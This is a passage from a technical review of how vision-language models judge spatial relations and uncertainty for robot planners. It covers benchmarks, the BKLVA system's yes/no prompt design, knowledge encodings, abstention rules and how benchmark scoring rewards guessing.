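The spatial-relation benchmarks VSR and What's Up date from the same period as POPE. What's Up no longer separates current models well. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* that six models of only about seven billion parameters scored between 94% and 98% on it. The same models scored between 53% and 58% on 3DSRBench, a newer multiple-choice test of three-dimensional relations.

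High scores on ordinary photographs can also come from a shortcut. Objects whose outlines touch in a photograph usually do touch, so a model can do well by comparing outlines without working out the scene's layout. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) removes that advantage with computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a flat floor. The 2D image suggests the right answer for half of the true/false statements and the wrong answer for the other half, so a model that relied only on outlines would score 50%.

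At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored between 76% and 86%. All three did better when the outline cues in the flat picture matched the truth. On medium scenes, GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time when the cues matched and 61% when they did not. In randomly arranged scenes, the cues for four of the five relations match the truth 82% to 99% of the time, so an ordinary test would barely show this gap.

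"Touching" is the relation in this test closest to "on". In every case where the outlines mislead about touching, another object hides part of the scene. When the point of contact was hidden, Opus 5.5 correctly reported the contact only 10% of the time. Some of those images may not show whether the objects touch, but the prompt allowed only "True" or "False", so the score doesn't show whether the model misread the image or lacked the evidence to answer.

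"Fits" means that an object could pass between two others, which is similar to a gripper having room to reach a cup. In one example, a cube looks more than twice as wide as a gap because it is nearer the camera. On the floor, the gap is 1.85 units wide and the cube 1.12, so the cube fits, but all three models answered that it did not. On medium "fits" statements with misleading pictures, GPT-5.5 scored 33%, worse than guessing.

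When given the objects' floor coordinates and an exact definition of each relation, the models answered 99% to 100% of the statements correctly. Dan concludes that they fail at working out the layout from the picture. Many robots carry depth cameras, which could help with this. Adding a depth map as a second image helped only a little. When Dan instead wrote out each object's exact position in the image and its distance from the camera, Opus 5.5's accuracy gap between helpful and misleading "fits" pictures fell from 32 to 10 percentage points, and GPT-5.5's fell from 65 to 17.

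### False and missed obstructions

UNOBench tests blocking more directly. The model has to name the objects the robot should remove first to reach a target. If a toy gun lies on a propeller that lies on a stapler, and the target is the stapler, the right answer is the toy gun. If nothing is in the way, the model should let the robot grasp the target straight away.

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots, often reported obstructions that weren't there. Every object was marked with a number so that the model could not confuse them. It was right about unobstructed targets 68.7% of the time in synthetic scenes and 36.0% in real ones. It also missed actual obstructions. Its F1 score (out of 100) for naming the right objects was 59 on easy synthetic scenes, 30 on medium ones and 5 on hard ones.

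Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the easy score to 69 and the hard score to 14. But accuracy on unobstructed synthetic targets fell from 68.7% to 54.6%. The examples seem to have made the model more likely to report obstructions, whether or not they existed. A test with only obstructed targets would have shown the improvement but not the drop in accuracy.

A much smaller model, UNOGrasp, did better after training on the benchmark's own synthetic scenes. It correctly judged 94.8% of unobstructed synthetic targets and 72.5% of real ones. The drop suggests that even specialised training doesn't carry over fully to real images. In 30 trials with a robot arm, UNOGrasp succeeded in 50% and the Gemini model in 40%, a difference of three trials.

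### Asking the model to reason first

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In ViPlan, it made little difference on average, even though it seems well suited to questions such as "Is the orange block the topmost in its column?", which a model could answer by listing the blocks. For the five main models, the share of tasks solved by the basic grounding method went from 47% to 44% with blocks and from 4% to 6% in the household. None of these models ran out of space for its reasoning, so a length limit does not explain the result.

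The averages hide large changes in both directions. On hard household tasks, InternVL3.5 38B's overall accuracy rose from 46% to 69% when it reasoned first, and its accuracy on "inside" rose from 61% to 86%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's overall accuracy fell from 82% to 62%. On medium tasks, Gemma-3 27B's accuracy fell from 63% to 39% on "next to" and rose from 55% to 81% on "reachable". A shift towards answering "yes" could cause both of Gemma's changes without any improvement in the model's perception.

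A model can't correct its misreading of an image by reasoning if it never checks the image again. In one failure that Merler and colleagues describe, a model wrongly reasoned that the orange block was not at the top of its column. The planner then found no valid plan, and the task ended.

Dan also found that a chain-of-thought prompt made almost no difference. Opus 5.5 stayed at 86%, GPT-5.5 stayed at 78%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 82% to 81%. Raising the models' built-in reasoning effort helped more. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading "fits" statements rose from 33% to 57%, which is still close to guessing.

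Training a model to reason about the specific relation appears to work better than asking it to reason. On UNOBench's hard synthetic scenes, Qwen2.5-VL trained only on final answers had an F1 score of 34. Also training it on written chains of obstructions, including how much of each object was hidden, raised the score to 50. The task involves tracing several objects in order, so the gain may be smaller for a single yes/no question.

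Zhao, Shah and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, making five models that other groups had trained to reason answer without reasoning by inserting an empty piece of reasoning before the answer. On four of five spatial tests, accuracy rose or fell by less than 2.5 percentage points. On the fifth, which needs several steps, two of the models improved by five to six points without reasoning.

The models were more uncertain when they skipped the reasoning on all four tests where uncertainty was measured, even where accuracy improved. Uncertainty was measured as entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible answers. Skipping the reasoning was unusual for these models, and that alone might have made them less certain. But if reasoning concentrates the probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct, a planner that uses the probabilities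 will treat a wrong "yes" as more certain than it should.

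## A robot system whose prompt forbids the answer unknown

Zhao and colleagues designed BKLVA, their system for Spot, for tasks in which the robot initially lacks important information, such as which cups on a table are empty. The system stores "unknown" as a separate value and plans actions to replace it with an answer, for example by moving the arm camera above a cup. Yet they prompt its vision-language model, GPT-4o, to answer yes or no "but never 'Unknown'".

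The two are compatible because BKLVA asks the model extra yes/no questions about whether a fact is known, and the combination of answers can express doubt. But only some predicates have these questions. NotBlocked, the predicate that allows the robot to move towards an object, has none.

### Two facts that hold three values

A classical planner stores only true and false facts, so a third value, "unknown", has to be encoded using those facts. BKLVA uses the encoding from *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2011), which creates two new facts for each fact P. K<sub>P</sub> means that the robot knows P is true, and K<sub>¬P</sub> means that it knows P is false. For the fact that a cup is empty, Zhao and colleagues call these KEmpty+ and KEmpty-.

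| KEmpty+(cup) | KEmpty-(cup) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | The robot knows the cup is empty |
| false | true | The robot knows the cup has something in it |
| false | false | Unknown |
| true | true | Contradiction |

The encoding also makes the closed-world assumption harmless for these facts. If neither KEmpty+(cup) nor KEmpty-(cup) is in the state, the planner treats both as false, and that combination means "unknown".

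Bonet and Geffner rewrite the actions so that any action that required P now requires K<sub>P</sub>. For example, an arm that could move only if its path was clear can now move only if the path is known to be clear. They also turn constraints between facts into extra planning steps. If a cup must be on one of three tables and is known not to be on two of them, the planner can add the fact that it is on the third.

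BKLVA applies the encoding to fewer facts. Zhao and colleagues say that any predicate can be true, false or unknown, but their list of VLM questions includes questions about knowledge for only two predicates, whether a container is empty and whether an object is inside a container. On and NotBlocked are ordinary true/false facts, and the actions require them in that form. The actions they list also don't encode the rule that a cup inside a box can't be on the table. That rule appears only in English, in the definition of On that the VLM receives.

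### Planning to look

In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the robot has to empty a closed drawer into a paper bin. The goal includes KEmpty+(drawer), and at the start the robot doesn't know what the drawer holds. Looking inside has two possible outcomes, and a complete plan would need a branch for each. Ten closed drawers would have 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations of outcomes.

BKLVA avoids branching by splitting every looking action into two actions with fixed outcomes. Here is one of the pair for cups, in shortened form:

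```
(:action ObserveEmptiness+
  :parameters   (?c - Cup)
  :precondition (and (CanObserve ?c)
                     (not (KEmpty+ ?c)) (not (KEmpty- ?c)))
  :effect       (KEmpty+ ?c))
```

The other action, ObserveEmptiness-, has the same preconditions and the effect KEmpty-. A classical planner can use either action, so it chooses whichever leads to the goal more easily. The plan is to go to the drawer, open it and find it empty. The robot carries out the first two steps, and the camera shows a blue block. The software records KEmpty-(drawer), detects that this differs from the planned effect, and calls the planner again. The new plan moves the block to the bin.

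A planner can choose which camera result to assume without making the robot act on invented facts. As *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) explains, the robot follows the plan only until the first sensing action, then updates its state with the real result and plans again. Optimistic assumptions can still lead to a worse plan. The same paper describes an alternative planner, SDR, that picks one possible starting state at random and assumes that the sensor readings will match it.

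Bonet and Geffner prove that their method reaches the goal if the actions have predictable results that don't depend on hidden facts, the constraints between hidden facts always hold, and the robot can get from any state it reaches to any other. They warn that optimism can be a bad policy when the robot can't return to an earlier state. This matters in a kitchen, where a robot can't undo tipping out a full cup.

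They tested the method on 545 grid puzzles, such as finding coloured balls and delivering them to the right places. It solved 462 of them, each within half an hour, including one with more than 10<sup>45</sup> possible starting states. They attribute some of the failures to time lost restarting the planner after each observation. Unlike a VLM, the simulated sensors in these puzzles never made mistakes.

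### Facts that never become unknown again

In BKLVA, an unknown fact can become known, but a known fact never becomes unknown. Bonet and Geffner prove this for problems that meet their conditions, and their guarantee depends on it. Each stretch of a plan either reaches the goal or makes at least one hidden fact known. There are finitely many facts and none becomes hidden again, so the robot can't keep looking forever.

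BKLVA's rule depends on four assumptions, which Zhao and colleagues list in a workshop version of the paper: observations are accurate, actions have predictable effects, nothing changes unless the robot changes it, and no information is lost over time. If a person fills an empty cup while the robot is in another room, the state still lists the cup as known to be empty.

A wrong answer from the VLM can also remove the action that would have corrected it. Both versions of ObserveEmptiness require the cup's contents to be unknown. Suppose the VLM receives an image of a full cup taken from a shallow angle and answers that the cup is known to be empty. The planner can no longer include a look into that cup, so it plans to pick the cup up and throw it away. BKLVA queries the VLM about its predicates again after each action, and a new observation can change a value from true to false. A later image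 might therefore correct the error, but only by chance, because the planner cannot plan an action to obtain that image.

Replanning doesn't catch every wrong observation either. Zhao and colleagues rely on it to handle incorrect or unexpected observations, but it starts only when an action's result differs from the plan or a new object appears. If the planner assumed that a cup would be empty and the model wrongly answers that it is, the observation matches the plan and the robot carries on. The planner always assumes the convenient outcome, so replanning will miss errors that match it.

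### How the questions handle a poor view

BKLVA sends the model images from Spot's cameras, one on the arm and five on the body, and asks about all the relevant predicates in a single query. The model writes a short explanation and a bracketed "Yes" or "No" for each predicate. For predicates labelled "KnownAsTrue" or "KnownAsFalse", the prompt also instructs the model to say "No" if it doesn't know.

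Suppose the model sees a cup only from the side. It should answer "No" when asked whether the cup is known to be empty, and "No" when asked whether it is known to have something in it. Together, the two answers mean "unknown". Forbidding the word does no harm here, because a question about what is known has a correct yes/no answer even when the cup's contents are unknown.

Plain On, Inside and Blocking have no such instruction. If the image cuts off the area in front of a cup, it supports neither "Yes" nor "No" as an answer to whether a glass blocks the cup. Zhao and colleagues write that BKLVA updates only those predicates that the VLM can determine confidently, but for a plain predicate the model has no permitted way to report low confidence. The system updates only objects visible in the current images, so a cup that is completely out of sight keeps its old values, but one that is half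 in view gets new values even if the model had to guess.

The wording of each definition then strongly influences the guess. The table shows what a model would answer if it followed the definitions literally and the image was cropped, dark or taken from a bad angle.

| Predicate | Rule in the definition | Literal answer in a poor view | Effect on planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| On(cup, table) | Yes if the cup is truly on top, otherwise no | No | The robot can't pick up the cup or check its contents |
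| Inside(cup, box) | Yes if the cup's shape overlaps the box's interior, no if the overlap is partial | No rule for a hidden cup, but "no" fits best | A goal of putting the cup in the box stays unmet |
| Blocking(glass, cup) | Yes if the glass stops the robot from reaching or viewing the cup, otherwise no | Yes if the glass hides the cup, no if the glass is out of the frame | None, because no listed action uses it |
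| NotBlocked(cup) | Yes if no obstruction is seen, otherwise no | Yes | All four actions that approach or view the cup stay available |
| NotInsideAnyContainer(cup) | No if the cup is inside something | No rule, but "yes" fits if no container is visible | The robot may pick up the cup |
| InHandViewFromTop(cup) | No if unsure or if the view is angled | No | The robot must move its camera above the cup before it checks the contents |
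| Any "KnownAsTrue" or "KnownAsFalse" predicate | No if unsure | No | With "no" to both, the fact is unknown and the robot can plan to look |

NotBlocked has the riskiest rule, because even a completely dark image would satisfy it. But the definition also begins with an instruction to "confirm" that nothing blocks the object. A dark image can't confirm that, so a model that followed this instruction strictly might answer "No". Zhao and colleagues don't report how GPT-4o handled such cases.

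Bonet and Geffner mention a respectable version of the same idea in robot navigation, called "freespace assumption" planning, in which a robot treats unexplored squares of a map as passable until its sensors find them blocked. The software records this as an assumption, and the robot senses a square's status before entering it. BKLVA instead stores the VLM's answer about NotBlocked as an observation, and none of its listed looking actions is meant to check that answer. BKLVA does question the VLM again after each action, which may still reveal the obstruction if the robot's next position gives a better view.

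Requiring the model to answer "No" for NotBlocked whenever it is unsure could instead leave the robot stuck in front of an accessible cup, unable even to move for a better view. Replacing NotBlocked with a pair of knowledge predicates, as Bonet and Geffner's method would, helps only if the designer also adds a looking action that the robot can take while it doesn't know whether the path is blocked. A wrong "Yes" would not necessarily cause a collision, since Spot's skills for individual actions include their own collision checks.

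Two other definitions could mislead a model even in good light. The definition of "inside" relies on overlapping shapes, but a cup standing in front of an open box can also appear to overlap it. For "empty", Zhao and colleagues give the example of a container with only a single colour visible inside, which also describes a white cup full of milk. Their description of a cup with contents mentions multiple colours, so an empty cup with a flower painted on the bottom would match it.

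### When the answers contradict each other

Splitting one fact into several questions makes contradictions possible. With two yes/no questions, three of the four combinations of answers are consistent, but "Yes" to both would mean that the robot knows that a cup is both empty and not empty.

In their list of definitions, Zhao and colleagues use a larger set of four predicates for the same fact: Unknown, Known, BelieveTrue and BelieveFalse. Four yes/no answers can combine in sixteen ways, but only three are consistent with how the looking actions use these predicates.

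| What the robot knows about the cup | Unknown | Known | BelieveTrue | BelieveFalse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not whether it is empty | yes | no | no | no |
| That it is empty | no | yes | yes | no |
| That it has contents | no | yes | no | yes |

In everyday English, someone can believe that a cup is empty without having enough information to be sure. Allowing for that would make two more combinations consistent, in which Unknown is true along with one of the two beliefs. Eleven of the sixteen would still be inconsistent.

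More questions also mean more chances for error. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, both answers in a pair would be right about 90% of the time, and all four in the larger set about 81% of the time. Real errors about the same cup are probably not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

In return, the larger set makes errors easier to detect. Changing any single answer in the table produces a combination that isn't in the table, so a short program could detect the error and ask again. With the pair, if the right answers are "No" and "No", one mistaken "Yes" turns an unknown fact into a known one, and the result looks normal. Neither version of the paper describes a consistency check for either set.

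Four "No" answers are especially problematic. Answering "No" whenever in doubt gives the right result with the pair, but with the larger set, a model in doubt should answer "Yes" to Unknown and "No" to the rest. If it follows the prompt's general pattern and answers "No" to all four, the state contains neither Known nor Unknown. Both actions for checking a cup's contents require Unknown, so neither is available, and no other listed action can make Known true for the cup. If the goal depends on knowing whether the cup is empty, the planner finds no plan, and BKLVA's main procedure reports that the goal is infeasible. The robot gives up because the model was unsure, even though looking into the cup would have shown whether it was empty.

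The inconsistent names in the prompt make such a mix-up more likely. The instruction about saying "No" uses "KnownAsTrue" and "KnownAsFalse", the sample questions use "EmptyKnownTrue" and "EmptyKnownFalse", and the definitions use the set of four. The prompt also describes every question as independent of the others. That is reasonable for separate relations, but the answers about one cup's contents make sense only together.

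The sample answers in the prompt contradict each other too. One puts an apple inside a bowl, with the explanation that it is "clearly contained" there. Others mark the bowl as known to be empty and the same apple as on the bowl, although the definition of On excludes objects inside a container. Zhao and colleagues, not GPT-4o, wrote the samples, without an image, to illustrate the answer format. They replaced the explanation with dots in six of the nine.

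Still, the model reads these samples before it answers the real questions. None of them shows "No" as the answer to both knowledge questions about the same object, which is the only way to express "unknown" with those two questions. Examples can influence a model's answers beyond their format, as the worked examples in the UNOBench tests seem to have done. It is unclear whether BKLVA's samples had a comparable effect, because Zhao and colleagues report no test with different samples.

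### Reasons to allow only yes and no

Zhao and colleagues don't explain why they forbid "unknown". One likely reason is that each answer fills one true/false slot in the planner's state. The state already represents an unknown fact by setting two slots to false, so the software would have to translate a literal "unknown" into that form. "Unknown" would also be hard to interpret as a reply to a question about knowledge. If the model is asked whether the robot knows that a cup is empty, "unknown" could mean that the cup's contents are unclear or that the model didn't understand the question.

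Yes/no answers are also easy to combine. *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision* (2026) uses them to find the object in an image that matches a description. Its software first produces a small set of candidates, such as boxes drawn around objects. It then asks the VLM about each candidate separately, requires "True" or "False", and applies a fixed rule to the answers. The rule is simplest when exactly one candidate is true. Allowing a third answer would require more rules, for instance for one "true" and two "unknown" candidates.

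A forced choice may also help by stopping a model from answering "unknown" to difficult questions it could answer. A robot that received "unknown" for every slightly shadowed cup would spend much of its time checking cups. BKLVA's format prevents this for On and Blocking but not for container contents, where a cautious model can answer "No" to both knowledge questions every time.

None of these reasons requires the designer to discard uncertainty. BKLVA forbids the answer "unknown" but can store unknown as a value, at least for some facts. The system of Athalye and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with BKLVA's, does nearly the opposite by allowing the answer "Unknown" but storing it as false. An engineer who checked only whether the prompt allows "unknown" would therefore misjudge both systems. Both use true/false facts in the planner, unlike the probabilistic system of Azran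 and colleagues.

### What the experiments compared

Zhao and colleagues tested BKLVA on three tasks in an environment built from photographs. Each state of the environment has a fixed photograph, and each action leads to another state or fails. The environment supplies facts that don't come from vision, such as whether the robot is holding something, and the VLM has to judge the rest.

In the first task, Cup Pick-Place, the robot moves cups from a table into a box. Everything relevant is in view, and the looking actions are included to test whether a system takes unnecessary steps. In Drawer Cleaning, the robot opens a drawer and removes what it finds. In Sort Weight, it takes sealed boxes out of a cabinet, weighs them and throws away the empty ones, which requires at least 14 steps.

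One comparison system acted at random, and the others used GPT-4o to choose actions. One of these gave the model the images directly, another first had it describe the images in words, and a third had it label predicates as true or false. Each system made ten attempts at each task. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, followed by a score that also accounts for the number of steps. A success by the shortest route scores 1, a success by a longer route scores less, and a failure scores 0.

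| System | Cup Pick-Place | Drawer Cleaning | Sort Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKLVA | 100% (1.00) | 80% (0.32) | 70% (0.46) |
| Predicate labels, then language-model planning | 90% (0.69) | 0% (0.00) | 0% (0.00) |
| Image descriptions, then language-model planning | 100% (0.49) | 10% (0.04) | 0% (0.00) |
| Planning directly from images | 30% (0.15) | 0% (0.00) | 0% (0.00) |
| Random actions | 0% (0.00) | 0% (0.00) | 0% (0.00) |

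BKLVA's lead on the two tasks with hidden objects is too large to be luck, even with only ten attempts. But those attempts repeated the same few scenes, and Drawer Cleaning had just one drawer and two objects, so the results are weak evidence of how often BKLVA would succeed in other kitchens.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the lead partly to gathering information only when needed. The Cup Pick-Place scores support this, because BKLVA took the shortest route every time while the other systems took unnecessary steps. Drawer Cleaning fits the explanation less well. A score of 0.32 with 80% success means the successful attempts averaged about 0.4, so they were typically about two and a half times as long as the shortest route.

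The experiment doesn't test the ban on "unknown". The most similar comparison system also used predicate labels, but it differed from BKLVA in at least two ways. A language model did its planning, and its state had no explicit record of what was unknown. Either difference could explain its failures with the drawer and the boxes. No system in the comparison was allowed to answer "unknown". Measuring the effect of the ban would require two versions of BKLVA with the same model, photographs and planner, only one of which could answer "unknown".

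The comparison is also dated because it uses GPT-4o. Newer language models can rival classical planners, so the language-model planners may no longer score zero. A stronger model might also answer BKLVA's own questions more accurately.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrated BKLVA on the real Spot robot with three cups on two tables. The robot moved its camera above the cups, found out which were empty and put those in a bin. They ran no other system on the robot and gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the parts can work together on real hardware, but not how reliably.

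Zhao and colleagues also don't report how accurate GPT-4o's yes/no answers were or explain why the five failed attempts in Drawer Cleaning and Sort Weight failed. An attempt could fail because the robot ran out of steps, got stuck or did something forbidden, such as picking up a full cup. A wrong answer from the model could lead to any of these. In the workshop version, they acknowledge that assuming perfect observations ignores perception errors and degrees of belief, and they suggest storing probabilities in future work.

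## What a forced yes or no does to uncertainty

A model can be unsure about a fact for several reasons, and the robot should respond differently to each. A bare "yes" or "no" hides both the doubt and the reason for it. The harm depends on what else the software saves from the model's output and on the consequences of a wrong answer.

### Four reasons for doubt

Take the question "Is the cup inside the box?"

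| Reason for doubt | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is hidden | The box is closed | Opening the box |
| The image is unclear | Glare covers the opening | Another photograph or a better model |
| The predicate is vague | Half of the cup sticks out | A more exact definition |
| The object is absent | The image shows no cup | Finding the cup or correcting the object list |

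In their grocery example, Azran and Keren distinguish a partly obscured view from a fully blocked one. Glare on the fridge handle or a bag in front of a shelf lowers the model's confidence, but the model can still give a probability. If the fridge door is closed, the image gives almost no information about the shelf, and their method allows an empty value, NULL, instead of a probability.

In S3E, Azran, Goshen and colleagues separate vagueness, which they describe as "in the eye of the beholder", from the model's own uncertainty. A robot that responds to vagueness by moving its camera will get a better picture of a half-inserted cup, but the picture won't settle whether the cup counts as inserted.

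When an image doesn't show an object, the right answer depends on whether the object is out of view or not in the room at all. If the kitchen contains no cup, "no" is correct for "Is the cup inside the box?" But "nothing blocks the cup" is also true in a strict logical sense, so the planner may send the arm towards a cup that doesn't exist. If the cup is out of view, the image doesn't show whether either statement is true.

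A single probability doesn't distinguish these cases. Suppose 95% of the cups on tables like this one have nothing in front of them. A well-calibrated model should give "nothing blocks the cup" a probability of about 0.95 even if the image is completely black. A slightly blurred photograph of an unblocked cup might also justify 0.95. The two images are equivalent for deciding whether to reach for the cup now, but the software can't tell from the number whether to turn on a light, move the camera or rewrite the definition.

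Current vision-language models (VLMs) may not give meaningful probabilities for facts the image doesn't show. Azran and colleagues, in their work on probabilistic grounding, write that one would expect probabilities near 0.5 for both "true" and "false" in such cases. They argue that this expectation is unreliable because VLMs learn mostly from questions whose answers are in the image, so a question about an object that isn't there is unlike their training data. They therefore offer the model a third answer, "null".

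### How the doubt disappears

Here are three invented examples of a model's probabilities when it may answer "true", "false" or "null". The second-to-last column shows what remains if the software removes "null" and rescales the other two probabilities to add up to 1. The last column shows what remains if it keeps only the written answer.

| Case | True | False | Null | "True" after rescaling | Text alone |
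|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.67 | Yes |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.67 | Yes |
| C | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.98 | Yes |

In case A, the model assigns 85% probability to "null", meaning there is too little evidence. Removing "null" raises the probability of "true" from 0.10 to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or about two-thirds. Keeping only the answer text discards that probability and leaves a plain "yes".

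Rescaling preserves the ratio of "true" to "false" but discards their combined probability. A and B therefore become identical, even though the model in B assigned little probability to "unknown". In case C, the software ends up with 98% confidence even though the model assigned most of its probability to "unknown". The 98% might still be a good estimate if nearly all such statements are true, but it would then reflect what is usual in kitchens rather than anything in this image.

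The calculation assumes that the prompt stays the same and that the software removes "null" from the model's output, as constrained decoding does when it blocks the word. Deleting the option from the prompt changes the model's input, so the probabilities for "true" and "false" may no longer have a ratio of two to one. They could be 0.55 and 0.45, or 0.90 and 0.10. An engineer therefore can't use a run that allowed "null" to work out the effect of deleting it, and has to test both prompts on the same images. If the planner accepts only true and false, the software can still offer the model all three answers, record their probabilities and make the final choice itself.

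### When abstaining is worth its cost

The standard rule for when to abstain comes from C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the probability of "yes" is p, then answering "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is also 1 − p. This is less than c only if p is greater than 1 − c. The same reasoning for "no" gives the yes/no form of the rule, as set out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020):

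$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } p > 1-c \\ \text{no} & \text{if } p < c \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, c is 0.2. The model should then answer "yes" when p, its probability of "yes", is above 0.8, answer "no" when p is below 0.2, and abstain in between. The middle range shrinks as the penalty for abstaining rises, and at c = 0.5 only p = 0.5 is left. Chow's rule therefore supports a forced choice whenever the penalty for abstaining is at least half the penalty for an error.

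*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which c, the penalty for abstaining, depends on the case. This suits a robot because abstaining usually means gathering more information. Tilting the camera over a nearby cup takes seconds, while weighing a sealed box may require a trip across the room.

The rule's main weakness is that it needs the true probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says these can't be known exactly in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule does poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Small errors often don't matter, because an error does harm only if it puts the estimate on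 the wrong side of a threshold. With c = 0.2, for example, the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96, since both are above 0.8.

### An example with unequal costs

Chow's basic rule treats both kinds of error alike, but breaking a glass is worse than leaving a cup on the table. Suppose the predicate is NotBlocked(cup). A false "yes" sends the arm into a glass, for a loss of 10, while a false "no" leaves an accessible cup on the table, for a loss of 1. Taking another look has a loss of 0.5, and we assume for now that it always settles the question. If p is the probability that nothing blocks the cup, the expected losses are 10(1 − p) for "yes", p for "no" and 0.5 for looking.

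| Probability that nothing blocks the cup | Cost of "yes" | Cost of "no" | Cost of looking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.0 | 0.30 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 | No or look |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 0.70 | 0.5 | Look |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | Look |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Yes or look |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.5 | Yes |

Looking has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the predicate is true is between 0.5 and 0.95. At 0.7, a model that outputs its more probable answer will output "yes", and acting on that answer has six times the expected loss of looking.

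Most of that loss comes from treating 0.7 as a "yes", rather than from the missing third option. If the robot can't look, "yes" has the lower expected cost only when p exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91. Software that applied this threshold to the probability would choose "no" at 0.7 and reduce the expected cost from 3 to 0.7. Being able to look would save only another 0.2. At 0.9, looking saves more than correcting the threshold does, because switching from "yes" to "no" saves 0.1 and looking saves a further 0.4. So part of the harm in a system that forces a "yes" or "no" and keeps only the text comes from treating every probability above one half as a "yes", whatever the costs.

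Looking is also worthwhile only if it is informative enough. If a look settles the question only half the time and otherwise reveals nothing, the robot incurs a loss of 0.5 for every look and still has to guess in half of cases. At a probability of 0.7, the expected loss from looking is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, which is more than the 0.7 for saying "no" straight away. With these losses, such a look isn't worth taking at any probability. The reason for the doubt therefore matters, because if the predicate is vague, another photograph settles nothing and only adds to the loss.

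### Why "no if unsure" is not always cautious

Whether "say no if unsure" is a cautious instruction depends on how the designer worded the predicate, as with a missing fact. Many designers would consider it cautious.

In the household domain that Azran and colleagues use, the robot can pick up an object only if Reachable is true for it. If the model wrongly answers "no", the planner adds an unnecessary step that drives the robot to the object, which makes Reachable true. A wrong "yes" makes the robot grasp at something too far away, so "no" is the cautious answer for Reachable.

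For Blocking(glass, cup), "no" is the risky answer if an action requires Blocking to be false. In the example with error penalties, a false "no" about Blocking has a penalty of 10 and a false "yes" has a penalty of 1. A robot that can't look should therefore treat the glass as an obstruction whenever the probability of Blocking is above 1/11, or about 9%. A model that gives Blocking a probability of 30% and follows "no if unsure" answers "no", even though 30% is above that threshold.

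The Inside predicate can cause the same problem less visibly. The household domain doesn't let the robot drive to an object inside a closed container. If a bowl is hidden in a cabinet and the model answers "no" to Inside(bowl, cabinet) because it can't see the bowl, the planner can send the robot straight to the bowl without having it open the cabinet first.

Some predicates have no cautious default. In the same domain, the robot can grasp an object only if it is holding nothing, and can put an object down only if it is holding that object. A wrong "no" for Holding lets the robot try to grasp with a full hand, and a wrong "yes" leads it to plan to put down something it doesn't have. Goals have the same problem. If the goal is for a cup to be in the box, answering "no" when unsure keeps the robot working. If the goal is for no cup to be on the table, answering "no" to On(cup, table) when unsure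 lets it stop too early.

One remedy is to word each question so that "no" is the safe answer when in doubt. If the image is dark, "no" is the correct answer to "Does the image show a clear path to the cup?" but could be wrong for "Is the glass blocking the cup?" A predicate such as Holding needs two such questions, one for each value, which is how BKLVA's known-true and known-false predicates work. A single instruction covering all the predicates at the top of a prompt can't do this.

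### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model may guess even when its prompt allows "unknown". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.01, while abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under such scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer.

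They reviewed ten benchmarks used in influential leaderboards and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little. Developers use such scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms, so the scores can favour models that guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini by accuracy. It answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest.

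Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how a test will penalise errors. In their earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they suggest telling it to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each error. The penalty is 3 points at a threshold of 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. This is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t.

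To make abstaining worthwhile, a benchmark must penalize wrong answers more heavily on yes/no questions than on open ones. With a penalty of one point, a model can raise its expected score by abstaining on an open question if its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. On a yes/no question, one of the two answers always has a probability of at least 50%, so abstaining never raises the expected score. A benchmark of yes/no predicates would have to deduct more than one point per error before answering "unknown" could improve a model's expected score.

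The argument applies only partly to a prompt like BKLVA's, because it concerns what training and model selection reward over many questions, and a prompt neither rewards answers nor changes the model's parameters. The argument can help explain why a model guesses even when "unknown" is allowed, but it doesn't establish that forbidding "unknown" causes additional errors.

An experiment in the 2026 paper comes closer because it changed only the prompt. Kalai and colleagues gave both models the SimpleQA questions again with an instruction never to abstain. The figures are percentages of all questions.

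| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
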